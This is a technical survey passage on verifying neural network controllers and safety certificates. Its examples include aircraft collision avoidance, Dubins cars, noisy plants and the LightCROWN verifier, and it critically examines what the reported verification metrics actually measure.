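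Standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot directly check the quadratic condition in a car-following example. If a car approaches the one in front at relative speed v and can brake at rate B, the gap must be at least v²/(2B). A second algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each nonlinear condition between linear ones and splits the inputs into regions that a standard verifier can check. When the verifier finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic identifies the surrounding region in which the ReLU network is linear. An SMT solver then checks the exact nonlinear condition there, which removes false alarms. For the aircraft problem, a naive rewriting could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

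Teuber and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, which are larger than the competition's. They considered intruders in level flight, altitude differences up to 8,000 feet, ownship climb or descent rates up to 100 ft/s, and τ from 6 to 40 seconds.

| Previous advisory | Counterexample regions | Minutes to the first | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
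| DES1500 | 49,428 | 2 | 327 |
| CL1500 | 34,658 | 5 | 311 |
| SCL1500 | 11,323 | 22 | 293 |
| SCL2500 | 7,846 | 32 | 267 |
| SDES1500 | 5,360 | 58 | 243 |
| SDES2500 | 5,259 | 83 | 220 |
| DNC | none (safe) | | 21 |
| DND | none (safe) | | 17 |

The two "safe" results do not make the whole system safe, because another network takes over as soon as one of those networks issues a different advisory, and six of the eight networks in the table have counterexamples. The analysis also leaves out COC advisories. The DNC proof needed the SMT solver's exact check because the linear approximations alone gave false counterexamples. A partial search found counterexamples even for DNC and DND when the intruder climbs or descends.

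Each counterexample region is a set of inputs on which the network is linear and gives forbidden advice for at least some inputs. The number of regions depends on how finely the network divides its inputs, so 49,428 regions need not cover more of the state space than 5,259. A counterexample shows that the network breaks the envelope's rule but doesn't prove that the aircraft collide, so Teuber and colleagues also give concrete encounters. In one, the network advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min and then reverses to a strengthened descent six seconds before a near mid-air collision.

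These findings don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 proof, because the networks and starting states differ. That proof starts from COC at τ = 40, while VerSAILLE checks every state in the invariant set with each previous advisory, including combinations that might never occur in a real encounter.

A complete list of counterexamples can also help repair a controller. In a preprint of the same paper, Teuber and colleagues found that a car-following network produced unsafe actions for about 3 percent of its inputs. They retrained it twice, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in the counterexample regions. The resulting network was safe except at very small gaps, where an emergency braking controller could take over.

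### ACAS Xu with turns

ACAS Xu is a system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns instead of climbs. Researchers had long used its networks for open-loop tests before *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed a set of closed-loop benchmarks. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. In VerticalCAS, τ is instead the time until they lose horizontal separation. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units.

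The networks take as input the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and both speeds. Once a second, the system chooses a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or no turn. A state is unsafe if the horizontal distance is below 500 feet and τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, is zero. If the aircraft fly at the same altitude, τ is always zero and the system uses only five of the networks.

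The printed formula for the intruder's direction appears to lack a factor of two. For an intruder straight ahead of an ownship flying along the y-axis, it gives −45 degrees instead of zero. Sheikhi and Bak published their simulation code, so anyone who rebuilds the benchmark can check the formula against it.

The eight tests, T1 to T8, begin with the aircraft at least 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart. T1 varies only the intruder's initial position, while T8 varies its position, speed and heading as well as the ownship's speed. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random simulations of each test with an intruder that flies straight. With τ = 0, they found collisions in all eight tests, from 4 in T7 to 5,963 in T2. These counts are calculated from published rates, which Sheikhi and Bak label as percentages in the column headings but describe in the text as collisions per million runs.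 The counts here treat the rates as percentages, because only that reading gives whole numbers of collisions.

With τ = 0, the full test, T8, produced 8 collisions. Bak and Tran had also found collisions earlier. Barring numerical error, the 8 runs refute the property, so even a more capable verifier could prove it only for parts of the initial set. Sheikhi and Bak consider verifying T8 out of reach for current tools. With τ above 25 seconds, a million runs of T8 produced no collision, but the property remains open because a true rate of three per million could produce the same result.

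Safety depends heavily on how the intruder behaves. When the intruder turned at a constant rate, T8 produced between 411 and 599 collisions per million runs. Sheikhi and Bak note that the system is clearly unsafe if the intruder is faster than the ownship and may turn towards it at every step, so that version is not a useful test of a controller.

### Obstacles and random noise

In the stochastic task, an agent must reach a target region without hitting either of two obstacles while random noise disturbs its motion. Žikelić and colleagues train a controller and a certificate V together to prove that the agent succeeds with probability at least p. The certificate must meet four conditions:

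1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 on the initial set.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step.

For p = 0.9, V must be at least 10 on the obstacles. To prove that the conditions are enough, we stop each run when it reaches the target or when V reaches 10. The average of V over all runs starts at 1 or less and cannot rise. At most 10 percent of the runs can reach 10, because a larger share would by itself bring the average above 1. The remaining runs must reach the target, because if they continued forever, the average would keep falling by ε per step and eventually become negative.

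This bound does not weaken with time, because V falls on average. The bound 1 − (γ + βH) used by Mathiesen and colleagues does weaken, because it allows V to rise on average by up to β per step. A later paper, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), uses a related certificate that must stay above a positive level outside the target. Along a run, its value tends either to zero, which means success, or to a value at or above a danger level.

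The fourth condition is the hardest to check because it involves an average over the noise. Žikelić and colleagues check it at the points of a grid and require an extra margin to cover the states in between. If every state lies within a distance d of a grid point, the margin is dK, where

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

The three constants limit how quickly the certificate, the plant and the controller can change. With L_V = L_f = 1, raising the controller's constant L_π from 1 to 10 raises K from 3 to 12, so the grid must be four times finer in every direction to keep the same margin. Training therefore penalises large constants in both networks.

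The controller and the certificate each have two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. The highest probability verified within the three-hour limit was 90.4 percent, which is a lower bound on the success rate and depends on which values of p the researchers tried. A simpler method, which first trained a certificate for reaching the target and considered the obstacles only afterwards, failed on this task.

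In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues began with a poorly trained controller. They could not verify it when they kept it fixed and trained only the certificate, but when they trained the controller as well, they obtained a bound of 80.9 percent after three rounds.

### Several moving vehicles

Each additional vehicle adds state variables and more pairs that can collide. The benchmark in *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) has three Dubins cars and nine state variables in total. Two cars collide if they come within 0.25 metres of each other. Each car heads for its own goal, and a joint safety filter adjusts the steering of all three. Because all three cars can steer to avoid a collision, avoidance is easier than in the aircraft problems, where the intruder does nothing to help.

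Kim and colleagues train a network to estimate the smallest margin between any two of three cars over a fixed time span if all three steer as safely as possible. Since the estimate can be wrong, they simulate three million random starting states and compare the predicted margins with the actual ones. They use the errors to calculate how much to subtract from every prediction so that a chosen share, such as 99 percent, of the states labelled safe really are safe.

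This guarantee is weaker than a verifier's because it applies to states drawn at random in the same way as the sample, so any particular state labelled safe may still lead to a collision. The uncorrected network made this mistake in 0.8 to 2.2 percent of test runs with the safety filter, depending on how aggressively the filter let the cars drive. An earlier method for learning control barrier functions made it in 28 to 31 percent.

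After the correction, no state that the network labelled safe led to a collision in the test runs, but in 6.8 to 16 percent of runs the network labelled a state unsafe although the cars did not collide. All the published percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 runs per setting. Even with no collisions from states labelled safe in 500 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.6 percent.

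## The Dubins car

The Dubins car is a point that moves forward in a plane at constant speed v and steers by changing its heading. Its state is the position (x, y) and the heading θ, and its only input is the turning rate u:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = u, with u between −ω and ω.

The car cannot stop, reverse or turn on the spot. At full steering it drives around a circle of radius R = v/ω, called the turning radius, and it cannot follow a tighter curve.

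The Dubins car is named after the American mathematician Lester Dubins, who in 1957 studied the shortest smooth path between two points when the direction at each end is fixed and the curvature is limited. Dubins proved that this path has at most three pieces, each a straight line or an arc of the tightest permitted circle. Many papers misspell the name as "Dubin's car", so a literature search needs both spellings.

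### Where a collision becomes unavoidable

Suppose the car has speed 1 and a turning rate of at most 0.5, so its turning radius is at least 2, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1. The car is at distance d from the obstacle's centre and heads straight for it. Its best option is to turn as tightly as it can to either side, around a circle whose centre is 2 units to that side. By Pythagoras, that centre is √(d² + 4) from the obstacle's centre. The circle misses the obstacle if this distance is at least 2 + 1 = 3, which requires d ≥ √5, or about 2.24.

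A car that begins its turn at this distance grazes the obstacle 1.7 seconds later, after turning through 48 degrees. A car that begins later will collide, even though it may still be more than one unit from the obstacle's edge. For an obstacle of radius r, the critical distance is √(r² + 2rR). Halving the turning rate to 0.25 raises this distance from 2.24 to 3.

The same calculation works when the obstacle is not straight ahead. Suppose the obstacle's centre is a units ahead of the car and b units to the side. If a is positive and a² + (|b| + 2)² is less than 9, no steering can prevent a collision. For any given heading, the positions that a controller must exclude cover an area of 4.67, about 1.5 times the obstacle's own area of 3.14.

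A certificate for this problem therefore has to depend on the heading. The obvious candidate, B = 1 − √(x² + y²), is positive inside the obstacle and zero on its edge, but it is not a control barrier function. If the car is at the edge and heading for the centre, B rises at rate 1 whatever the input, because steering changes the heading at once but the position only later.

### Six versions of the problem

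Published versions differ in what the car must do and in which part of the problem is a neural network. In Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper, the car must follow a path, while *VertexCBF* uses the round obstacle from the example above. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues use an unmanned aircraft that must avoid a tree trunk. Mathiesen and colleagues add random noise to a car that drives in a circle. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025), a car must get past three obstacles to reach a target. The competition report by Sasaki and colleagues includes a unicycle, whose speed can change.

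| Problem | Speed | Turning rate | Initial set | Requirement | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path following | 1 | unlimited, or within ±3 | distance from the line within ±1, angle within ±π/16 | distance within ±5, angle within ±π/2 | controller and certificate |
| Round obstacle | 1 | within ±0.5 | none given; the learned safe set serves | avoid a disc of radius 1 | certificate |
| Tree trunk | 1 | any that meets the safety condition | none given; the certified set serves | avoid the trunk | certificate |
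| Noisy circle | 1 | fixed at 1/0.95 | one state, (−0.95, 0, 0) | both coordinates within ±1.9 for 10 steps | certificate |
| Reach and avoid | −8 to 8 | within ±5 | a small set around a chosen start | avoid three rectangles and reach a target box | controller |
| Unicycle | a state variable | no stated limit | a box 0.05 wide in both position coordinates and 0.01 wide in heading and speed | reach a box around the origin within 10 s | controller |

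Only the path-following and unicycle results are proofs about a learned controller. The tree trunk and noisy circle results are proofs about a learned certificate, and the other two results come from simulation tests.

### The largest safe set, computed on a grid

The round-obstacle problem has only three state variables, few enough to compute the largest safe set numerically using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Let c(x) be the car's clearance in state x, which is its distance from the obstacle's edge, with negative values inside the obstacle. The value V(x) is the smallest clearance the car will ever have if it steers as well as possible from state x. The largest safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0.

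For example, a car 2 units from the obstacle's centre and heading straight for it currently has a clearance of 1. Its tightest turn brings it within √8 − 2 = 0.83 of the centre, so V is 0.83 − 1 = −0.17 and the state is unsafe. If the car starts 3 units away instead, V is 0.61.

V satisfies the equation

min{c(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x) · f(x, u)} = 0.

Neither term may be negative, and at least one must be zero. If the first is zero, the car will never come closer to the obstacle than it is now. If the second is zero, the best steering keeps V constant along the path.

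A grid solver begins with V = c at every grid point and works backwards in time. For each point, it finds the best value the car can reach a moment later and keeps the smaller of that value and c. It repeats this until the values settle. With 100 grid values per variable, the car's grid has a million points, while a grid for a vehicle with five state variables would have ten billion. *VertexCBF* has grid solutions for only seven of its 15 systems, none with more than four state variables.

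The result is a numerical reference, not a proof, because the solver approximates derivatives and computes V only at the grid points. For the round obstacle, the formula with a and b provides an independent check. The benchmark's box covers coordinates from −4 to 4 and every heading, and by the formula, 92.7 percent of its states are in the largest safe set. This figure counts a car that drives out of the box as safe, because the benchmark's constraint concerns only the obstacle.

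### Learning the safe set with VertexCBF

*VertexCBF* trains a network to approximate V without a grid. Training on the equation alone can fail because the equation has useless solutions. For instance, the constant V = −1 satisfies it everywhere, since the clearance is never below −1 and a constant has zero gradient. But this solution labels every state unsafe. *VertexCBF* therefore also trains the network on estimates of V at sampled states.

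It computes these estimates using the fact that the turning rate enters the equations linearly. The term that depends on steering is u multiplied by the derivative of V with respect to heading, so the best choice is full left or full right, depending on the sign of that derivative. These two extreme inputs are the "vertices" in the method's name. Each estimate looks ahead 150 steps of 0.05 seconds. There are 2¹⁵⁰ sequences of left and right turns, too many to try, so at each step the search keeps only the 1,000 partial sequences with the largest minimum clearance so far.

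The search labelled 50,000 states in 27 seconds. Training a network with four layers of 32 sine units then took 2 minutes 15 seconds. The network's output is c minus a nonnegative quantity, so its safe set cannot include any part of the obstacle.

The table compares this method with two alternatives, one that uses no labels and one that takes its labels from a planner that samples turning rates from the whole permitted range. The last column gives calculated values for a rule that excludes only the obstacle, assuming the best possible steering. Overlap is the number of grid points in both the learned set and the reference, divided by the number in at least one of them. False-safe is the share of states labelled safe from which the car hit the obstacle in simulation, and false-unsafe is the share of states labelled unsafe from which it did not.

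| | No labels | Full-range labels | Full-left or full-right labels | Obstacle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference | 99.56% | 99.66% | 99.80% | 97.5% |
| False-safe | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 2.5% |
| False-unsafe | 4.75% | 4.33% | 2.25% | 0% |

An overlap of 97.5 percent therefore requires no knowledge of the car's dynamics. The difficult states, those outside the obstacle from which a collision is unavoidable, make up only 2.4 percent of the box. Relative to the size of that region, the disagreement with the reference is about 8 percent for the left-or-right labels, 13 percent for the full-range labels and 17 percent without labels. The methods differ more by this measure than by overlap, although all three learned most of the region.

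The simulations cover 5 seconds, during which the car can turn at most 143 degrees, so they would miss a collision that happens when the car comes back around. *VertexCBF* offers no guaranteed bound on the network's error, so its learned function is a candidate that a verifier would still have to check.

The form of the network's output also matters. When the network represented V directly, training on the equation alone led it to label every Dubins state unsafe. With the left-or-right labels, representing V directly raised the false-safe rate from 0.04 to 0.18 percent.

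### Proofs for the tree-trunk task

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues do prove their certificates correct, by checking every linear piece of a ReLU network that the zero level crosses. Their aircraft follows the Dubins model at speed 1. During training, its steering came from a formula rather than a network:

u = −sin ψ + 3(x₁ sin ψ + x₂ cos ψ)/(0.5 + x₁² + x₂²),

where ψ is the heading. The formula never asks for a turning rate above about 3.1, so the aircraft's path never curves more tightly than a circle of radius 0.32. The proof does not depend on this formula. It shows that a safe input exists at every state on the certificate's boundary, and a safety filter must then choose such an input.

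All eight certificates in the timed comparison passed. The smallest, with one layer of 32 units, had 436 boundary pieces and took 7 seconds. One layer of 128 units had 5,695 pieces and took 185 seconds, while two layers of 64 had 6,545 pieces and took almost 3.3 hours. Nearly all of that time went into finding the pieces, and checking them took only 18 seconds. The solvers dReal and Z3 each ran for more than six hours on all eight certificates.

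The method also detected an invalid certificate. The team stopped training a network with 10 units after five passes through the data, and the verifier found that the network's supposedly safe region overlapped the unsafe set.

### Path following

Zhao and colleagues ask a car to follow a straight line. Its position along the line doesn't matter, so two state variables are enough, the distance d from the line and the angle φ between the car's heading and the line:

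ḋ = sin φ, φ̇ = −u.

The controller has one hidden layer of 5 ReLU units, and the certificate has one hidden layer of 10 units with a smoothed ReLU. Training both took 26 seconds on average over five runs, and the solver iSAT3 verified the final pair in 8.3 seconds. Dropping the third variable probably makes verification much faster, since iSAT3 needed 1,345 and 6,071 seconds for networks of the same size on two other systems with three state variables.

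The proof covers all time, but the task requires very little steering, so the turning constraint that makes a Dubins car difficult to control is almost absent. In the worst starting state, the car is 1 unit from the line and heading away from it at 11 degrees. If it turns with radius R, it drifts another 0.019R before it runs parallel to the line. It stays within 5 units if R is below 208, which takes a turning rate of only 0.005. The base version has no limit on the turning rate, and the limited version allows 3, about 600 times what the car needs.

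A verified controller can also follow the line poorly, and the safety specification alone doesn't distinguish it from one that follows the line well. Zhao and colleagues' first controller kept the car within the permitted 5 units but let it settle far from the line. Training with a larger safety margin reduced the error, but it stayed above 0.5. They then added training terms that favour coming to rest on the line, and the car settled close to it.

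### A noisy car and the failure of sum-of-squares

Mathiesen and colleagues use a car with no controller network. It moves in steps of 0.1 seconds and turns at a constant rate of 1/0.95. Without noise, it would follow a circle of radius 0.95, apart from a small error due to the discrete steps. Random noise disturbs the heading at every step. The certificate, a network with three layers of 128 ReLU units, gives a lower bound of 87.0 percent on the probability that the car stays safe for ten steps.

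Sum-of-squares programming gave no useful bound for this car, although the team divided the state space into cells, replaced the sine and cosine in each with linear bounds and tried certificates of up to degree 15. On a polynomial plant with two state variables, the sum-of-squares bound rose from 0 at degree 4 to 68 percent at degree 13, and the computation failed at degree 15. The network reached 99 percent on the same plant. On a linear plant, both methods gave bounds above 99.9 percent, and sum-of-squares was much faster.

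The 87 percent is a poor measure of how dangerous this car is, because no amount of noise can push its position out of the safe box in ten steps. The car moves 0.1 units per step and its first step is straight ahead, so it can shift sideways by at most 0.9. Starting from −0.95, it cannot get past −1.85, which is inside the limit of −1.9. The other limits are farther away.

The only remaining way to fail is for the heading to leave the model's domain, which ends at 90 degrees on either side. If the published noise parameter of 0.01 is a variance, this happens in about 5 percent of runs. If it is a standard deviation, it almost never happens. In both cases, much of the gap between 87 and 100 percent exists because the bound is loose. A longer horizon would make the test more meaningful only with a larger domain, because even a car without noise passes 90 degrees at the fifteenth step.

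### Cars that can change speed

Xu and colleagues call their vehicle a Dubins car, but the controller sets its speed as well as its turning rate, and can stop the car or reverse it away from an obstacle. Their method works backwards along a planned path to the target. For each time step, it computes a set of states from which some permitted input leads into the next set, whatever the disturbance. It then trains a separate network for each step, using 100 sampled states, to steer the car towards the centre of the next set. Training took 7 to 9 minutes for each of three starting points.

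The backward sets show that a safe input exists, but not that the network chooses it. Xu and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 runs from each starting region, and every run reached the target safely. They turned this result into a guarantee using conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranking. If one more run comes from the same random process, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,001, so the chance that it is worse than all the others is at most 1 in 1,001, which gives the reported 99.9 percent.

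The guarantee covers random disturbances, not worst-case ones, and holds on average over possible sets of test runs. A particular controller that succeeds in all 1,000 runs could still fail about 0.3 percent of the time. However, the simulated disturbances were three times as large as the problem statement allows, which makes the test harder.

Anyone who rebuilds this benchmark should work from the published code, because two of the three printed starting points are inconsistent with the printed sets. The point (4, 0.5) lies inside an obstacle, and (0.5, 4.5) lies outside the operating area, where the second coordinate goes no higher than 2.

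Xu and colleagues chose statistics because they consider reachability tools impractical for tasks with many time steps. The competition's unicycle suggests that such tools may be worth trying. Its state adds the speed s to the Dubins car's three variables:

ẋ = s cos θ, ẏ = s sin θ, θ̇ = u₂, ṡ = u₁ + w,

where w is a disturbance of at most 0.0001. The controller has one hidden layer of 500 units, learned by imitating a planner, and updates its output every 0.2 seconds. The vehicle starts about 10.5 units from the origin at a speed of about 1.5. Within 10 seconds, it must reach a box in which its position, heading and speed are all close to zero. The tool CORA verified all 50 control steps in 8 seconds, according to Sasaki and colleagues. The initial set is very small, however, and there is no obstacle to avoid.

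The competition's navigation task uses the same four variables and does include an obstacle. Both inputs must lie between −1 and 1. Unlike a Dubins car, the robot can slow down, stop or reverse. CORA took much longer to verify the ordinarily trained controller than the one trained to handle uncertainty, because it had to split the problem repeatedly.

*VertexCBF* includes a problem with five state variables, in which a robot must avoid a pedestrian walking at constant velocity. Computing a reference solution on a grid is infeasible at this size, but the differences between training methods are much clearer. Without labels, the false-safe rate was 6.1 percent, compared with 0.16 percent for the left-or-right method, which here uses the extreme values of both acceleration and turning rate. Full-range labels gave a false-safe rate of 0.26 percent, but 37 percent of the states the network rejected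 were safe.

The developers also ran the resulting safety filter on a real robot. In ten trials, one or two pedestrians deliberately stepped into the robot's path, and it avoided them every time. In one trial, the robot briefly left the learned safe set, which the developers attribute to wheel slip, delayed perception and other differences from the model. They had trained the network with the radii of the robot and the pedestrian each set 5 centimetres too large, and this margin compensated for the error.

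## What the reported numbers measure

Papers on these systems report verdicts, run times, counts of regions, percentages certified, set sizes and probabilities. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. LightCROWN, a verification method from May 2026, is the main example because its developers tested it on a pendulum, a Dubins car and a planar quadrotor (a drone that moves in a vertical plane).

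### LightCROWN on three systems

*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks control barrier functions that are tanh networks. To bound a certificate's gradient over a cell, a verifier has to bound the slope of tanh at every neuron. CROWN implementations do this with general-purpose linear approximations. LightCROWN instead uses the fact that the slope, 1 − tanh²(z), equals 1 at z = 0 and falls steadily as z moves away from 0. For example, if a neuron's input z lies between 1 and 2, the slope lies between its values at those endpoints, 0.42 and 0.07.

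LightCROWN covers the certificate's zero level with cells from a regular grid. The verified rate is the share of these cells for which it proves that some admissible input stops B from rising. The table gives rates and run times for certificates with one hidden layer. CROWN is a baseline adapted from the code of Hu and colleagues (2024), and BBV is the branch-and-bound method that Wang and colleagues used on their pendulum. Adversarial training means training on the worst states that a search finds near each sample.

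| System | Cells per variable | Hidden units | Training | CROWN | BBV | LightCROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 600 | 6 | regular | 91.1%, 62 s | 90.8%, 35 s | 91.1%, 62 s |
| Pendulum | 600 | 6 | adversarial | 99.2%, 28 s | 99.2%, 48 s | 99.3%, 27 s |
| Dubins car, 3 variables | 50 | 64 | regular | 83.4%, 112 s | 84.1%, 140 s | 86.0%, 116 s |
| Dubins car | 50 | 64 | adversarial | 75.6%, 96 s | 75.7%, 84 s | 90.5%, 80 s |
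| Quadrotor, 6 variables | 6 | 8 | regular | 48.8%, 425 s | 48.8%, 421 s | 71.2%, 264 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 8 | adversarial | 37.5%, 1,503 s | 42.1%, 1,502 s | 92.8%, 903 s |

LightCROWN makes almost no difference on the pendulum but a large difference on the quadrotor. The abstract mentions success rates of "up to 100%", but the highest rate in the published tables is 99.3%.

The car also differs from the one in the previous section. The printed equations are ṗx = cos φ + ε and ṗy = sin φ + η, where ε and η are the inputs. Taken literally, these equations allow the controller to push the car sideways or cancel its forward motion, which a Dubins car cannot do.

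### Verdicts and run times

Of these figures, only a verdict can indicate a proof, but tools label their verdicts differently. LightCROWN's algorithm returns "UNSAFE" as soon as one cell has used up its permitted splits, even though the bounds on that cell may just be too loose. This verdict is usually called "unknown". None of the 72 rates in the two published tables reaches 100 percent, so the comparison includes no proved certificates.

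A run time can cover training and checking together or checking alone. Wang and colleagues report both. Their pendulum run with branch and bound took 1,214 seconds in total, and each check took 16.2 seconds on average. An SMT solver took slightly less time per check, 14.7 seconds, but it needed 1.34 seconds to find each counterexample, compared with 0.004 seconds for branch and bound. A check therefore yielded roughly 11 counterexamples with the solver and 4,000 with branch and bound. Only the run with branch and bound ended in a proof.

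LightCROWN's times are measured from a trained network, so they leave out the extra work of adversarial training. They also include time spent on cells that the method never certified. On the quadrotor, CROWN ran for 1,503 seconds and failed to certify 62.5 percent of the cells, so the time a proof would take is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues call LightCROWN "61% faster" on the quadrotor with regular training and "40% faster" with adversarial training, but the first figure compares speeds and the second compares times. Measured by the reduction in time, the two gains are almost equal, at 38 and 40 percent.

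Runs that hit the time limit can distort an average. dReal's average of 989 seconds on the pendulum of Wei and colleagues leaves out the two runs that exceeded an hour. Counting each of those as one hour raises the average to 2,295 seconds, which is still an underestimate.

Reported run times rarely include the time spent tuning a tool. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each team supplies its own parameters, and the run times exclude the hours spent finding them. The organisers correct for start-up time, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. Without that correction, start-up would account for most of the measured time in many results, since the fastest tools solve a typical ACAS Xu instance in about two seconds.

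### Regions examined and regions certified

The number of regions measures how often a verifier had to split, but it predicts run time poorly. Vertovec and colleagues examined 25,446 regions in 25 seconds for a certificate with two layers of 64 units. A certificate with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units needed only 9,142 regions but took 145 seconds, because each region required more computation.

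Tools also split regions differently. Vertovec and colleagues cut a region in two, while LightCROWN halves the range of every variable at once, which gives four pieces for the pendulum and 64 for the quadrotor.

The share of regions certified depends on which regions are included. Vertovec and colleagues report a share of the whole state space, whereas LightCROWN's rate covers only boundary cells. Suppose the zero level crosses 2,000 of the 360,000 cells in the pendulum's grid, and the verifier fails on 180 of them. The rate would be 91 percent for the boundary cells and 99.95 percent for the whole grid.

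A safety condition that holds on 99 percent of the boundary does not prove that a set is safe, because trajectories can leave through the remaining 1 percent. Suppose the certified set is a disc of radius 1 and the state circles its centre at one radian per second. Its distance r from the centre changes at the rate 0.99 − r, except in a sector 3.6 degrees wide, where r grows at rate 1. The state moves inwards at 99 percent of the points on the edge. But after each lap it reaches the sector at about r = 0.988, and crossing the sector adds 0.063, which takes it out of the disc. Every trajectory that starts away from the centre escapes within two laps.

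The uncertified cells could also be harmless, since the verifier's bounds may be loose there. The rate doesn't distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues give a related figure for certificates they did not verify, the share of test points that violate the barrier condition. For one earlier method it was 0.0013 percent, or 13 violations on a grid of a million points.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter test, Ḃ ≤ −αB, with α up to 0.5. With regular training, LightCROWN's rate on the quadrotor fell from 71.2 percent at α = 0 to 13.2 percent at α = 0.1. B is zero on the boundary, so α affects the result only because each cell extends beyond the boundary to states where B is positive. With only six cells per variable, much of the drop may come from the width of the cells.

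The stricter test, with α = 0.1, also reversed the two methods' order for the regularly trained car. CROWN certified 50.5 percent of the boundary cells and LightCROWN certified 47.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to LightCROWN's upper bounds on Ḃ clustering just below zero, while some of CROWN's lie much lower. But a lower upper bound is tighter, and the paper describes LightCROWN's gradient bounds as strictly tighter. If they were tighter in every cell, LightCROWN would certify every cell that CROWN does. Perhaps the bounds are tighter only for each neuron separately. Adding up exact ranges for separate neurons ignores that all the neurons depend on the same state, and linear bounds can keep some of that dependence.

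### The size of the certified set

A certificate can score 100 percent and still be almost useless because the set it certifies is too small. In the worked example with ẋ = x + u and a clipped controller, B = x² − c² is a valid certificate for an invariant set even when c = 0.01. A verifier would certify the set's entire boundary, but the set covers only 0.7 percent of the safe set. Prescribing an initial set that the certified set must contain prevents this, but many benchmarks for control barrier functions do not prescribe one.

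The formula that Vertovec and colleagues check holds at every state outside the certified set, regardless of the inputs there. A constant certificate that leaves the certified set empty would therefore satisfy the formula on 100 percent of the state space.

Training can make the proof easier but the safe set smaller. Wang and colleagues add a small margin to the loss so that the conditions hold strictly, and they note that this shrinks the safe set. They compare sizes only in a plot, where their set is larger than that of an earlier neural method and smaller than the Hamilton-Jacobi reference. LightCROWN's tables give no sizes. The omission doesn't affect the comparison between verifiers, which all checked the same networks, but it does affect the comparison between training methods. Adversarial training raised LightCROWN's rate on the quadrotor from 71.2 to 92.8 percent, but the tables don't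 show whether the certified set shrank.

When a paper does give a volume, its meaning depends on the reference region. In the pendulum problem of Wang and colleagues, the safe set fills 67 percent of the domain, so even a perfect certificate could not cover more than that. Wei and colleagues treat their whole domain as safe, so their 72 to 75 percent is not directly comparable with coverage in Wang and colleagues' problem.

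### Success rates and probability bounds

A random seed fixes the initial weights and the samples used in training, so two seeds can give two different networks. The success rate over seeds is the share of training runs that end in a verified network. A few runs give little information about the true rate, because a method that succeeds 55 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of five successes in a row. Reporting only the best run is even less informative, because a method with a true success rate of 20 percent has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten runs. LightCROWN's tables give a single figure for each setting, so they do not show how much the results vary between seeds.

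A success rate describes the training procedure, as the percentage of seeds that give a verified controller. A seed may fail because the network is bad or the verifier is weak. Even when the rate is 80 percent, each verified controller can be safe from every initial state. A probability bound describes one closed loop, so a stochastic controller with a safety bound of 80 percent may fail in up to one run in five.

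A probability also means little without its time horizon and the source of the randomness. The randomness comes from noise in the plant for Mathiesen and colleagues, and from the choice of starting state for Kim and colleagues.

### A boundary search that can miss the boundary

Another weakness of LightCROWN's verified rate is how the cells are chosen. The search, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Hu and colleagues, evaluates B at every corner of a grid cell and keeps the cell only if two corners have opposite signs. The stated assumption is that B is "approximately monotonic" within small cells. If B only rises or only falls along each coordinate, its largest and smallest values are at corners, and the search is reliable.

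This assumption can fail even for a disc. Let B = x² + y² − 1.1025, so that the certified set has radius 1.05, and suppose one cell runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in x and from 1 to 2 in y. B is positive at all four corners, so the search discards the cell. But the top of the disc extends into the cell between x = −0.32 and x = 0.32, and B falls from 0.15 at the lower corners to −0.10 midway between them. The search also discards the matching cell at the bottom, so it misses about a fifth of the boundary in total. If the plant pushes the state outwards only on those parts of the boundary, every cell that the search keeps can pass even though the set is not invariant.

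A network with two tanh units can hide its whole boundary. Take

B(x) = tanh(10(x − 0.3)) − tanh(10(x − 0.7)) − 1

on a grid with corners at whole numbers. B is close to −1 at every corner, but it is positive between about 0.3 and 0.7. Let the unsafe set run from 0.4 to 0.6 and let the plant be ẋ = 1. A trajectory that starts at zero is in the unsafe set after 0.4 seconds. The search keeps no cells, so the algorithm has nothing to check and returns "SAFE".

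A finer grid reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The pendulum's grid has 600 cells per variable, so a strip like this one could go undetected only if it were narrower than 1/600 of the range. On the quadrotor's grid, a strip almost a sixth of the range wide could go undetected. Discarding a cell only when guaranteed bounds show that B has the same sign throughout the cell would remove the risk. LightCROWN already computes such bounds for the cells it keeps, and Vertovec and colleagues apply them to every region.

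The algorithm tests whether the certified set is invariant but not whether it avoids the unsafe set, so a complete safety proof needs a second check.

### Tolerance, rounding and verdicts without proof

Verifiers and the programs that check their answers both work with finite precision. In earlier editions of VNN-COMP, a counterexample counted even if it violated the specification's constraints by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a property requires an output below 1 and the largest possible output is 0.99995. One tool can prove the property while another submits the input that gives 0.99995 as a counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.0001, both answers count as correct. dReal's tolerance creates a similar ambiguity for certificates.

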